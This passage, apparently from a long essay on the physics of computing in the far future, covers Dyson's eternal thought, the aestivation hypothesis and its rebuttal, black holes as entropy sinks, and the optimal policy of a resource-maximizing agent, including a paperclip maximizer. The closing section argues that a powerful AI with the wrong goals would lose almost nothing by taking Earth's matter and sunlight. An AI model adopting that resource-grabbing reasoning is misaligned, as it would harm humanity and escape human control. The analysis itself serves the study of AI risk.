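Dyson's scaling hypothesis assumes that every energy in the copy shrinks in proportion to the temperature. The gap between energy levels then shrinks too, so the temperature never falls below it. The objection therefore amounts to a claim that engineers could not keep making such copies forever. They certainly could not do it with ordinary atoms, whose size and energy levels depend on the fixed charge and mass of the electron.

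Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that a thinking machine need not consist of parts of fixed size. His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. If the cloud has width L, the energy of these forces is proportional to 1/L, so the grains' momentum is proportional to 1/√L. The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to the cube of the product of width and momentum, or L^(3/2). Each time the cloud doubles in width, every grain can store another 1.5 bits, and the cloud never settles into a lowest state.

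Dyson concluded that both sides were right. Life cannot last forever if it is digital, storing information in discrete states of fixed devices, but it may if it is analog, storing information in quantities that vary continuously. Krauss and Starkman replied that they believe life is digital in the long run.

Their argument assumes a fixed volume, so it does not cover every finite amount of matter, as the cloud shows. But Dyson did not explain how the cloud would compute. Cooling it is also a problem, because a cloud held together by inverse-square forces shrinks and warms up when it loses energy. The society would have to use energy to make the cloud expand, but this need not ruin the plan, since even scattering all the grains completely takes a finite amount of energy.

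Freese and Kinney suggest another way that computing might go on forever. The horizon limits how long a wave can be, and so sets the lowest energy available. If the horizon keeps growing, lower energy levels keep appearing. They call this argument "obviously speculative" and doubt whether a system that gained new levels would still count as finite.

Neither escape works if dark energy is constant, because the horizon stops growing. In *Scientific Eschatology*, Noyes and Lindesay point out that a horizon of fixed area has finite entropy, which limits how much information the region inside can hold. With their horizon radius of 16.6 billion light years, the limit is about 4 × 10^122 bits. They also suggest running an engine on the horizon's heat, but heating its boiler above the horizon's temperature would take at least as much work as the engine produced.

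### Finite memory and repeated thoughts

A society with a fixed amount of matter and devices of fixed size has a limited memory. It must erase old records to make room for new ones, and Krauss and Starkman give this as another reason why thought cannot last. Erasure on its own does not use up the supply, however, because it takes less energy as the temperature falls. On Dyson's schedule, the energy for the nth moment of thought is proportional to n^(−3/2), and the sum

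1 + 1/2^(3/2) + 1/3^(3/2) + …

goes on forever but adds up to only about 2.6. Erasure is fatal only if the temperature has a floor or the machine runs out of lower energy states.

Finite memory has a second effect, which no amount of energy can prevent. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. If it receives no new information from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2^b steps and then repeat the same sequence. New information can't postpone this forever because, as Krauss and Starkman calculate, any civilization can collect only a finite amount. "All organisms would ever do is relive the past," they write. Repetition could take a long time to begin. If a kilogram of matter stored one bit per nucleus, the number of possible states would have about 3 × 10^24 digits.

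A machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi can produce only a finite number of correct ones if its memory is fixed, however long it runs and however much energy it has. This is because its output must eventually repeat in a cycle, which the decimals of pi never do.

Freese and Kinney accept this limit. As long as the expansion accelerates, material for building more memory moves beyond the horizon. They conclude that life as a whole may be immortal, although "any individual is doomed to mortality".

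Dyson thought immortality was hardly worth having if one must eventually forget one's origins. He suggested storing information in something like the angle between two stars, which can be measured more and more precisely as the stars move apart. The capacity of such a memory grows only as the logarithm of time t. On Dyson's schedule, the number of moments a society lives through grows as t^(1/4), so the number of digits needed to count them also grows as the logarithm of t. The society could therefore keep count of its moments but record almost nothing about each one.

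### Endless computing in a collapsing universe

If the universe collapses, the sky gets hotter, and a society could try to think faster as the end approaches. Dyson showed that this fails in a smooth collapse. The sky's temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left. A society that ran at the sky's temperature would have only a finite number of thoughts before the end, yet would need infinite energy to have them. Running hotter would allow more thoughts but would still take infinite energy.

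The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler nevertheless proposed the final anthropic principle, which *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal, 2008) summarizes as the idea that intelligent information processing will never die out. Tipler later described a collapse of the universe that would allow this. Life spreads throughout the universe and steers it to contract faster in some directions than in others. The uneven contraction creates temperature differences that grow without limit and provide unlimited energy. Computers speed up so much that they complete infinitely many steps before the final moment, which Tipler calls the Omega Point. In *The Physics of Immortality*, he also claims that the central doctrines of Judeo-Christian theology follow from physics.

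Astronomers observe that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which counts against the main objection to computing forever, that the universe must collapse. The astronomer Martin Rees writes in Prospect's *The science of eternity* that this collapse, known as the big crunch, is out of favour. The axion model of dark energy predicts a collapse in about 20 billion years, but the evidence for it is thin.

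Tipler's scheme would face another problem even in a universe that did collapse. At any time before the end, the computers would have completed only a finite number of steps, so infinitely many would remain. Infinitely many would therefore have to take place in the last 10^-43 seconds, for which physicists have no tested theory. Completing even one step in so short a time would require energies far beyond any that experiments have explored.

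### What decides each case

| Behaviour of dark energy | Do the surroundings stay cold enough? | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, w = −1 | No, they reach a floor | Nothing further: computing ends |
| w constant and below −1 | No, they warm up | Nothing further: computing ends sooner |
| w constant, between −1 and −1/3 | Yes | Whether machines can grow forever and wake reliably |
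| Quintessence with n below −2 | Yes | The same |
| Quintessence with n from −2 up to 0 | No, they cool too slowly | Nothing further: computing ends |
| Dark energy fades to nothing | Yes, they cool as t^(−2/3) | The same as for w above −1 |
| Collapse | No, they heat up | Whether life could steer the collapse, and unknown physics |

Where the table lists computing as ending, the total is finite but could still be enormous. Where the surroundings stay cold enough, computing can continue without limit only if matter also lasts forever. Dyson assumed, "on grounds of simplicity", that protons never decay. If they do, a cloud of dust could not survive. Even with stable protons, he thought it most likely that large objects would eventually collapse into black holes by tunnelling, after about 10^(10^26) years. By his estimate, only grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would escape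 this collapse, which gave him another reason to favour a cloud of dust over a solid machine.

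## Whether to spend resources now or wait for a colder universe

If dark energy is constant, an agent can erase only a finite number of bits and must choose when to erase them. Erasing a bit by releasing heat to the sky takes energy in proportion to the sky's temperature, and the sky will keep cooling for more than a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a patient agent should therefore gather energy, store it and do nothing until the cooling ends, and they used this to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. Bennett and colleagues replied in 2019 that an agent does not have to put its entropy into the sky, and that this removes most of the reason to wait.

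### The argument for sleeping

The sky is now at 2.7 kelvin and will eventually cool to the de Sitter temperature, about 10^30 times colder. A joule stored until then would power 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it does today. The mass of the Earth, converted entirely to energy after the wait, would power about a hundred times more computing than the whole observable universe could if it were converted now. Sandberg and colleagues call this strategy aestivation, the biological term for dormancy during a hot summer.

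A mind that runs on a machine can pause the machine for a trillion years, and it would experience the wait as an instant followed by an enormous reward. The usual reasons for preferring early rewards are also weak here, according to Sandberg and colleagues. A civilization that has spread across many galaxies has removed most of the dangers that could destroy it while it waits, and it has little left to learn from the present universe. It would also gain little by starting early on a small scale. The number of bit erasures per joule grows exponentially as the universe cools, so energy spent before the cooling ends yields almost no computation by comparison.

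The full factor of 10^30 requires a machine as cold as the sky, but a machine's own heat raises its temperature as the fourth root of its power P. Erasures per second are proportional to power divided by temperature, so they grow as P^(3/4). But a fixed store of energy lasts for a time proportional to 1/P, so the total number of erasures falls as P^(−1/4). An agent with a deadline gets the most erasures by spreading its energy evenly over the time it has, and that total grows only as the fourth root of the time.

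The paper calculates three cases for a civilization the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 160 million light years, that converts about 2 × 10^45 kilograms of ordinary matter into energy. The last column compares each case with using the energy from the same matter today, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^84 bit erasures.

| What limits the machine | Power (watts) | Temperature (K) | Running time (years) | Erasures | Gain over today |
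|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protons decay after 10^33 years | 5.7 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 10^33 | 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
| Further cooling no longer prevents errors | 10^10 | 10^-8 | 6 × 10^44 | 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Only the mass available | 10^-75 | near 10^-30 | about 10^130 | 10^115 | 10^30 |

The first row corrects an error by Sandberg and colleagues, who give 10^80 erasures in both the preprint and the accepted manuscript. The power, time and temperature they state imply about 10^90, and the same matter could power more than 10^80 erasures even today.

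Only the last case reaches the famous factor of 10^30, and it needs a machine that works for about 10^130 years, long after the last black hole has evaporated. If protons decay, the machine's matter will not last long enough even for the second case, so the first case, with a gain of a few hundred thousand, is the realistic one. A longer proton lifetime hardly helps, because the count grows only as the fourth root of the lifetime. The present experimental limit, 2.4 × 10^34 years for the favoured kind of decay, would raise the count by a factor of only about 2.2. The wait would also be shorter, because the sky will cool to 10^-8 kelvin within about 350 billion years and the machines in the first two rows would gain almost nothing from further cooling.

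### Sleepers and the empty sky

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked where everybody was, since a civilization only slightly older than ours should have had time to spread across the galaxy. The aestivation hypothesis answers that the others are asleep. It rests on six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can spread over large volumes and control what is there.
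3. They can coordinate their own members.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some of them aestivate.
6. A sleeping civilization is almost invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues regard early civilizations and wide expansion as likely, and add that if either assumption is false, Fermi's question already has a different answer. They find it harder to judge whether civilizations can coordinate and defend themselves. Both abilities matter a great deal to a civilization that sleeps until the universe is colder, because it has to leave machines on guard to stop latecomers from taking its matter and impatient members from starting early. The machines might, for example, prevent anyone from launching self-copying probes. Such guarding would also explain why we see no civilizations. Most answers to Fermi's question fail to explain this, because a single unusual civilization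 is enough to refute them. If we live inside one very large guarded territory, the owner's rules would look to us like universal behaviour.

A sleeping civilization would still want to prevent matter from escaping for good, so the hypothesis can be tested. Collisions between galaxies fling gas and stars into empty space. Steering a galaxy clear of a collision over a billion years would give off far more light than the galaxy's own stars, and astronomers have seen neither that nor anyone pulling clusters together. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers nearby care only about their own neighbourhood, or have spread widely without caring whether their outposts stay in contact.

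Stars pose a problem for the hypothesis, which treats the 0.07 per cent of their mass that they radiate as too little to be worth a visible effort to collect. In an online discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, commenters objected that a small share of such a large total is still a large amount. One added that if the lost starlight is trivial, the guards have no reason to stop a less patient civilisation from collecting it, and we should see signs of that collection.

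The objectors have the stronger case on the numbers, at least for an agent whose goal is linear in resources. Over its life, the Sun will radiate energy equivalent to about 4,000 times the mass of Mercury, the planet that would supply the mirrors for the swarm described earlier. Mirrors that caught a third of the light would therefore yield energy equivalent to more than a thousand times their own mass, if the agent could store it. Such an agent would surround the stars with swarms before it went dormant, and the swarms would be easy to see.

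### Where the entropy can go

Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting helps under some conditions, and they start with a model in which it does. A computer records its errors on a tape of N bits and has to erase the tape when it is full. It has a store of energy that can do a lot of work but absorb almost no entropy. The only other thing in the model is the sky, whose temperature T falls on a fixed schedule. The tape's entropy can go only into the sky, so erasing the tape takes NkT ln 2 of work. The computer can therefore erase the tape more times with the same energy if it waits for the sky to cool.

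The trouble lies in the store, which resembles almost nothing in the real universe. The reply goes as follows:

1. To erase a bit is to move one bit of entropy off the tape and into something else.
2. Most matter today is far from balance, with hot bodies beside cold ones, so it can take up more entropy without any change in its total energy.
3. An agent that controls a hot body and a cold body can run an engine between them, and use the work to pump entropy from the tape into the cold one.
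4. It can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. By then they have absorbed as many bits as they had negentropy at the start.
5. The sky takes no part in any of this, so its temperature makes no difference to the count.

Sandberg and colleagues in effect treated all of a body's energy as free energy. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that their summary of the argument was fair.

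It is natural to suspect that using a reservoir early must spoil what it could do later, under a colder sky. It does not, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a body holds energy U and entropy S, and the agent eventually runs it down against a sky at temperature T. Apart from a remainder for what the body still holds once it is as cold as the sky, the work available is U − TS. Dividing by kT ln 2 gives the number of erasures:

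U/(kT ln 2) − S/(k ln 2).

If the agent has already put n random bits into the body, U is the same as before and S is larger by nk ln 2. The final run therefore erases exactly n fewer bits, and the total over all time is unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson says in the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that an agent can use the negentropy it has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

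This changes the decision, because waiting to use those bits gains nothing and risks losing them to a rival's attack or a hardware failure. If the universe collapses, as in the axion model of dark energy, the sky will never get colder than about 1.6 kelvin, and an agent that planned to wait a trillion years would get nothing. However, the agent can erase bits early in this way only up to the negentropy of what it controls. A very cold sky would allow far more erasures, and to make those later the agent has to save its energy.

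Storing the energy may be harder than the calculation suggests. A rock holds its rest energy without containment for as long as its protons last. Once an agent turns part of the rock into heat, it has to confine that heat for hundreds of billions of years, and any that leaks into a warm sky can't power later erasures. A careful agent would probably begin by using temperature differences that will vanish anyway, such as the one between starlight and cold planets.

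Bennett and colleagues also reject two claims that Sandberg and colleagues make about cooling. The first is that cooling a machine below its surroundings always dissipates something. An ideal refrigerator uses up no negentropy. An agent that runs one from a battery moves negentropy from the battery into a temperature difference, and can get it back by letting the cold side warm up through an engine. The second claim is that direct contact with the coldest bath is the most efficient way to cool. Heat that flows directly from warm to cold creates entropy that an engine in between would have avoided. A computer makes fewer errors when it is cold, but an agent can refrigerate it and does not necessarily have to wait for the universe to cool.

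### Greedy and patient strategies

Suppose an agent has used up every difference within its own matter, so that everything it owns has the same temperature T_R. The only colder thing left is the sky, at temperature T. When matter with heat capacity C cools by a small amount dT_R, it gives up heat C dT_R, and an ideal engine turns a share 1 − T/T_R of that into work. Adding up these amounts until the matter is as cold as the sky gives

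W = CT(β − 1 − ln β),

where β is the ratio of the starting temperature of the matter to the temperature of the sky. Each erasure into the sky takes kT ln 2, so the number of erasures is

N = (C/k ln 2)(β − 1 − ln β).

For large β this is nearly proportional to 1/T, as the aestivation hypothesis says.

If a kilogram of rock at 300 kelvin has a constant heat capacity C of 1,000 joules per kelvin, then C/(k ln 2) is about 10^26 bits. Real rock has a much lower heat capacity when it is very cold, so the example only illustrates the formula. In this example, the sky is at 3 kelvin now and will be at 0.003 kelvin in about 120 billion years.

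An agent that runs its engine at once has β = 100. The bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4, and the agent erases 9.9 × 10^27 bits by the time the rock is as cold as the sky. An agent that waits until the sky reaches 0.003 kelvin has β = 100,000 and erases 1.0 × 10^31 bits, about a thousand times as many.

The hasty agent cannot catch up by using each new temperature difference as the sky cools further, because a small drop of ΔT in the sky's temperature yields only about (C/k ln 2) × ½(ΔT/T)². Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total yield roughly halves.

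| What the agent does after running the engine at 3 K | Further bits erased by the time the sky is at 0.003 K |
|---|---|
| Runs it once more, at the end | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| Runs it 10 times, at equal ratios of temperature | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Runs it 100 times | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Runs it continuously | 0 |

Bennett and colleagues call spending now greedy and waiting patient. The greedy agent loses because it radiates heat into the sky while the sky is still warm, which is the only step it cannot reverse.

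### Walling off part of the sky

Even an agent whose matter is all at one temperature need not wait, because it can make a second reservoir. It builds a large insulated container of fixed volume, containing only microwave background radiation at the temperature of the sky. An engine can run between the agent's warm matter and the container until they reach the same temperature, and the entropy from the tape ends up in the trapped radiation. The energy is still inside, so the agent can use it again once the sky is colder.

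For the kilogram of rock, a cubic container 2,300 kilometres on a side would be large enough. The rock and the radiation would reach the same temperature, about 3.3 kelvin, after 9.4 × 10^27 erasures, 95 per cent of the greedy agent's total. Because the trapped radiation will be warm compared with the future sky, it adds about 750,000 joules to the agent's later supply, more than twice the heat the rock gave up.

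The container would be far too large to be practical for one kilogram of rock. Sandberg and colleagues, who considered wrapping a whole galaxy to keep its gas in, estimate that a graphene sheet weighs less than a millionth of a kilogram per square metre. Graphene walls would still weigh about 24,000 tonnes here, and they could hardly insulate anything. A larger container does better because its volume grows faster than its wall area, but at 3 kelvin a graphene sphere would need a radius of about 28 million kilometres before the radiation inside could hold as much heat as rock weighing as much as the sheet. Bennett and colleagues assume that a small amount of insulating matter is enough, but say that they have not worked out the ultimate limits of insulation.

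### What is left of the case for waiting

According to Bennett and colleagues, an agent has reason to delay its erasures only once two conditions hold. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop any of it from wasting negentropy, either internally or by exchanging heat with the sky. It must also have used up that matter's negentropy, so that nothing it possesses is out of equilibrium with anything else. From then on, new entropy can only go into the sky, and waiting helps in the way the formula describes.

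Until then, the cooling sky gives an agent a reason to expand. The agent can make any matter it controls, even a cold lump with no usable energy, into the wall of another container. It would already want fuel and hot stars for their negentropy, and the falling temperature makes inert matter useful too.

The result counts against the aestivation hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox. An agent that understood it would act now, especially to stop stars from radiating their energy into the warm sky. Hanson adds that a machine wastes less energy when it runs slowly, which is a reason to start as soon as possible rather than sleep, and that a civilization would have to watch for attacks in any case.

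Bennett and colleagues list several of their reply's limits. Their model treats the sky as an infinite heat bath, but a machine of finite size may have access to only a finite number of its waves. As the radiation thins out, anything in contact with it takes longer to reach its temperature. Even a photon mass 10^17 times smaller than experiments can detect would change how radiation behaves at the lowest temperatures. They therefore leave open whether waiting would be worthwhile even once their two conditions hold.

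Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković seem never to have published an answer. In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg still imagined arranging to be woken in a trillion years, "when the universe is more to my liking". But the long-lived civilization described in the same interview stays awake, getting its energy from its stars while they burn and afterwards from matter falling into black holes.

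*Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) examines what the temperature in Landauer's formula means when horizons are involved. It separates the heat an eraser gives to its immediate surroundings from changes in the cosmic horizon's energy. The distinction matters to a very patient agent because the factor of 10^30 depends on treating the horizon's temperature as that of an ordinary heat bath.

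### Black holes as places to put entropy

A hot body and a cold one can absorb only so much entropy, but the same mass could absorb far more as a black hole. The entropy of a hole of mass M that does not spin is

S = 4πGkM²/ħc,

where G is the gravitational constant. One solar mass comes to about 1.5 × 10^77 bits. Converting the same mass into energy and erasing bits into today's sky would give about 7 × 10^69, some 20 million times fewer.

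| Use of one solar mass | Most bits erased |
|---|---|
| Energy, with entropy going into the sky at 2.7 K | 7 × 10^69 |
| Black hole that takes up the entropy | 1.5 × 10^77 |
| Energy, with entropy going into a sky at 10^-8 K | 2 × 10^78 |
| Energy, with entropy going into a sky at the de Sitter temperature | 7 × 10^99 |

The hole does so well because it is so cold. Landauer's formula seems to apply to it directly. *Generalized Entropies and Black Hole Area Quantization from Landauer's Principle* (2026) finds that an evaporating hole meets the limit exactly, if T is the temperature of its radiation. *Landauer bound in a regular Bardeen black hole* (2026) credits Cortês and Liddle with an earlier version of this argument. *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics* (2019) reasons in the other direction, treating erasure as throwing a bit into a hole. The particle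 that carries the bit must be small enough to fall in, which sets its minimum energy. A larger hole admits a particle of lower energy but also gains more entropy from each joule. These effects cancel, so the entropy added per bit does not depend on the hole's size.

In 1997, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on a mailing list that an advanced civilization could use black holes as refrigerators to erase bits with less energy. Hanson (1997) objected that erasing a bit takes one bit of entropy at any temperature, and that black holes are valuable because they are by far the largest source of negentropy. Dai answered that the negentropy an agent can get from a source is its free energy divided by its temperature, so free energy still matters. Hanson then explained that erasing bits in a cold place achieves no more than erasing them in a hot place with a heat engine between the two, and Dai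 (1998) agreed. Twenty years later, Hanson made much the same point against the aestivation hypothesis.

A black hole already has all the entropy the formula gives for its mass, so it can take in more only by growing. The gain from each added kilogram is proportional to the mass already there. If an agent fed one solar mass of energy to the heaviest confirmed black hole, of about 41 billion Suns, the hole could take up around 10^88 bits. For the same reason, a thousand solar masses in one hole have a thousand times the capacity of the same matter in a thousand separate holes. A resource-linear agent that relies on black holes therefore has a reason to bring its matter together, which it otherwise would not.

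It also means that natural processes are wasting this capacity. When a heavy star collapses into a black hole of ten solar masses, for example, the entropy rises to about 10^79 bits without anyone having erased any information. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that 2.5 per cent of the mass going into new stars ends up in black holes. Only stars above about 25 solar masses collapse in this way, so they suggest that a civilization might seed gas clouds with dust to make them form smaller stars. Their aim was to save matter, but saving room for entropy is a further reason to do this.

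An agent would find it hard to fill a black hole efficiently. Dropping in a kilogram of warm rock would get rid of roughly 10^26 bits of entropy but raise the entropy of a solar-mass hole by about 10^47 bits. To use the hole's capacity well, the agent has to send in heat that is hardly warmer than the hole, and radiation that cold carries very little entropy. A solar-mass hole, at about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, could take in only a few hundred bits a second, so filling it would take around 10^67 years, about as long as it needs to evaporate.

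Heat radiated at a higher temperature enters a black hole faster. *Life under a black sun* (2016) imagines a planet orbiting a black hole that is colder than the sky. Its inhabitants would take energy from the sky and send their waste heat into the hole. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) estimates that a solar-mass hole and today's sky would provide 250 watts this way. The power is proportional to the square of the hole's mass, so the heaviest confirmed hole would provide about 4 × 10^23 watts, a thousandth of the Sun's output.

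A black hole can serve as a heat sink only while the sky is warmer than the hole. Sandberg and colleagues expect a hole of a billion solar masses to become warmer than the sky after about 520 billion years. Its radiation then becomes a very faint source of energy for any agent that can wait. An agent that had already used the hole as a sink would lose almost nothing. Filling a solar-mass hole would reduce a later total of about 7 × 10^99 bits by 1.5 × 10^77, provided that the agent could collect the radiation for the 10^67 years the hole takes to emit it.

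## What an agent does if more resources always serve its goal

If an agent has a resource-linear goal, wants as much computing as possible over all time, and has no competitors, the limits described so far determine most of its policy, including the order in which it should do things.

### The policy in order

The agent should launch its probes before anything else. Each year of delay puts about 1.8 parts in 10 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year, so if other stars are roughly like it, the expansion of space puts matter out of reach about 2,700 times faster than stars radiate it away.

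The agent then has to keep the resources it has reached. Sandberg and colleagues point out that guard machines have a fair chance of lasting forever even if the agent adds spare copies very slowly. Suppose each machine has an even chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace the failures. If the agent keeps 2 log₂ t copies in century t, the chance that all of them fail in that century is 1/t². From century 10 on, these chances add up to about 0.1, so the guards have roughly a nine in ten chance of never dying out. After a trillion centuries the agent needs only 80 copies. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, which would not be true if they were attacked or shared a design flaw.

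After that, the agent can reduce losses inside its territory, starting with the largest. It can stop heavy stars from forming and collapsing into black holes by adding a small amount of dust to gas clouds. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a galaxy forming one solar mass of stars a year would need about 10^-5 solar masses of extra dust a year, and its stars already produce over 200 times that much heavy material.

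Preventing galaxies from colliding and scattering their matter takes far more resources. An agent that changes a galaxy's speed by 300 kilometres per second has to move the galaxy's dark matter too. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would use up 3.5 per cent of the galaxy's total mass, or practically all its ordinary matter, even with light as the exhaust. The rocket equation gives only about 0.1 per cent for that speed. If ordinary matter is 5 per cent of the total, a 0.1 per cent loss would use about a fiftieth of it, so the manoeuvre is worthwhile only if a collision would scatter more than that.

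Next the agent builds its memory. It should keep most of its matter as atoms for as long as it can, because the same kilogram can store bits for a very long time and still serve as fuel at the end. More memory lets reversible programs erase less often, but idle bits also pick up errors, so beyond some size adding memory uses more negentropy than it saves. The agent runs each step near the speed at which friction and errors waste equal amounts of negentropy. It puts the resulting entropy into temperature differences within its own territory while any remain, and only then releases heat into the cooling sky.

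### Whether to put out the stars

A star loses 0.07 per cent of its mass as light. Whether that mass is worth saving depends on what else the agent could get from the same matter.

| How the agent extracts energy | Share of the mass it obtains | Starlight as a share of the possible yield |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversion to energy | 100% | 0.07% |
| Dropping matter into a black hole | 5.7% | about 1% |
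| Fusing everything to iron | about 0.7% | about 10% |

An agent limited to fusion would have strong reason to collect starlight. An agent that could convert matter completely into energy would lose only a tiny fraction of its energy by ignoring starlight, but for each Sun-like star that fraction equals the mass-energy of about 225 Earths. A resource-linear agent would take any gain larger than the energy needed to get it, and here that energy is small. Lifting all the Sun's matter out of its own gravity takes about 4 × 10^41 joules, which the Sun radiates in 30 million years. Dismantling the Sun early would therefore yield a net gain even if the machinery wasted nine-tenths of the energy. Catching the light in mirrors is easier, and the agent can do that while it prepares to dismantle the star.

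The figure of 0.07 per cent is too low for the smallest stars. They give off around 0.4 per cent of their mass, but so slowly that an agent arriving within a hundred billion years would find most of their fuel unburned.

### Paperclips, counted two ways

A paperclip maximizer would follow much of the same policy, but the details depend on how it counts paperclips. Suppose first that it wants the largest possible number at one moment. The fastest probes can reach about 2.5 × 10^50 kilograms of matter, excluding dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies. At one gram each, that makes 2.5 × 10^53 paperclips. Nearly all of this matter is hydrogen and helium, which the agent would first have to fuse into iron. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases about 0.9 per cent of its mass as energy, so the process would supply its own power. If the agent could use only the iron that already exists, about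 a thousandth of the total, it would make around 3 × 10^50 paperclips.

An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to put out the stars. The total number of protons and neutrons determines how many paperclips it can make, and fusion doesn't change that number. Matter that falls into a black hole is permanently lost as paperclip material, so the agent would try to prevent every black hole from forming. It would gain little from a colder universe, and at the end it would turn its own machines into paperclips.

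Suppose instead that the agent counts paperclip-years, so that one paperclip lasting ten years is worth ten lasting a year. Suppose also that protons decay with the shortest lifetime experiments allow, 2.4 × 10^34 years. Spare matter then decays as fast as paperclips do, so the agent should turn everything into paperclips and recast damaged ones as they lose atoms. The total would be about 6 × 10^87 paperclip-years. Making the paperclips ten billion years later would lose less than one part in 10^24 of that, so the agent would hurry to claim matter but not to make paperclips.

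If protons are stable, the agent would instead do best to keep a modest stock of paperclips and an enormous reserve of fuel to maintain them, leaving most of its territory without paperclips. By Dyson's estimate of how slowly solids flow, an untended paperclip would lose its shape in about 10^65 years. Melting and recasting it takes about a kilojoule. A gram of matter converted entirely into energy would power some 10^11 recastings, enough to keep one paperclip in shape for about 10^76 years. A gram held as fuel therefore provides about 100 billion times as many paperclip-years as a gram made into an untended paperclip.

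### Other goals

An agent that needs one connected civilization would haul matter home instead of settling distant galaxies. An agent that wants to keep its parts separate for safety would prefer to settle those galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues note that the expansion of space protects such an agent by exponentially increasing the distances between its parts.

A goal about one place can take few resources or vast ones, depending on how long it runs. Keeping Earth as brightly lit as it is today takes 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Doing so for 10^14 years would take the energy in 6 × 10^21 kilograms of matter, less than a tenth of the Moon's mass. Doing so for 2.4 × 10^34 years would take the energy in about 700 billion Suns, so an agent that wanted only a sunlit Earth for as long as matter lasts would have to take over a galaxy.

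An agent that discounts the future has less reason to expand far. The volume it can claim grows as the cube of time t, so if it discounts at a rate δ per year, the value of that volume is proportional to t³e^(−δt), which peaks at t = 3/δ. An agent that discounts at 1 per cent a year puts the most value on what it can reach in 300 years and almost none on other galaxies. At a rate of a billionth a year, the peak comes at about three billion years. Sandberg and colleagues expect a selection effect, since agents with high discount rates would rarely start projects that take millions of years.

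An agent that needs only modest resources to meet its goal still benefits from backups and guards, but the benefit of adding more shrinks very fast. If a machine fails half the time, each extra copy halves the risk that every copy fails, so with 80 copies that risk is less than one in 10^24. Such an agent might keep collecting matter if doing so had no downside, but almost any downside would stop it.

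### Rivals and racing

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) models two groups from the same solar system racing to a target 200 light years away. The richer group holds 80 per cent of the resources and launches at once at 83 per cent of light speed, arriving after 240 years. If the poorer group also launches at once, it reaches only 55 per cent of light speed and arrives after 361 years. But if it first collects material from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It must collect for at least seven years to gain enough speed, but for no more than 40, or the other group's lead becomes too long. The richer group could have won by using the same strategy.

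*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how such races would affect colonists over many generations. A colony grows on the resources of one star and then launches seeds, which are ships that found new colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so the first seed to land owns it. If each colony at the leading edge could expect to found more than one colony farther out, some could leave a little sooner with fewer seeds, pull ahead, and still increase in number. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until an average colony at the edge launches everything it can quickly gather to found exactly one successor.

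This kind of competition rewards speed, but it does not use up every resource. Hanson's colonists leave behind whatever cannot support rapid growth. That may include most starlight and most of the mass in stars, because large projects to collect them take too long. Few colonists stay to use what is left, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up.

Sandberg reaches a more reassuring result with different assumptions. If a share f of some matter becomes probes and the rest supplies their launch energy, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) of light speed. Using half the matter as fuel gives 87 per cent of light speed, and using 86 per cent gives 99 per cent, so adding more fuel soon yields very little extra speed. By the same formula, a single solar mass could send more than 50,000 tonnes to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed. Probes that fly so far in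 one trip also pass through few generations, so selection has little time to favour hasty ones.

Rivals could still waste a great deal by sending more ships instead of faster ones. Sandberg compares extra probes at the speed limit to lottery tickets. In a simple contest model from economics, n equal rivals compete for a prize, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total resources used. In equilibrium, they together use up a fraction (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is half for two rivals and nine-tenths for ten. The model fits only as long as extra ships keep winning extra territory. If the first ship to arrive holds a star securely, and everyone already flies at the limit, most of the resources used gain nothing and a sensible rival would stop earlier.

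Taking territory that someone already holds is harder. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that an invasion fleet has to carry fuel to stop, whereas a missile does not. By Sandberg's figures, a ship braking from 87 per cent of light speed must start with 3.7 times its final mass if its rocket is perfect, and about 64,000 times if it uses fusion. The defender can also destroy its own resources before the invader arrives. A resource-linear rival gains nothing from destroyed resources, so at equal strength it has good reason to accept a border. This reasoning does not cover a rival that wants the other side to lose, or one that strikes first out of fear.

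A single coordinated agent avoids using all these resources and can test its probes before launching them. In cases between this one and Hanson's frontier, the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). Sandberg is more precise about the timing, arguing that colonies need to agree on rules before they lose contact because nobody can enforce new ones afterwards.

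### Would such an AI leave Earth its sunlight?

A powerful AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to use Earth's matter if its goal were served in proportion to the resources it used, so the size of the universe is less reassuring than some people think. The total is finite, so anything the AI left unused would be a permanent loss to its goal. Bennett and colleagues showed that even cold, inert matter has a use. The loss from sparing Earth can be measured as Earth's share of the 2.5 × 10^50 kilograms of usable matter within reach.

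| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could use |
|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth for the rest of the Sun's life | about 10^-33 |
| The Earth itself | 2 × 10^-26 |
| One month's delay in expanding | 1.5 × 10^-11 |
| One year's delay | 1.8 × 10^-10 |

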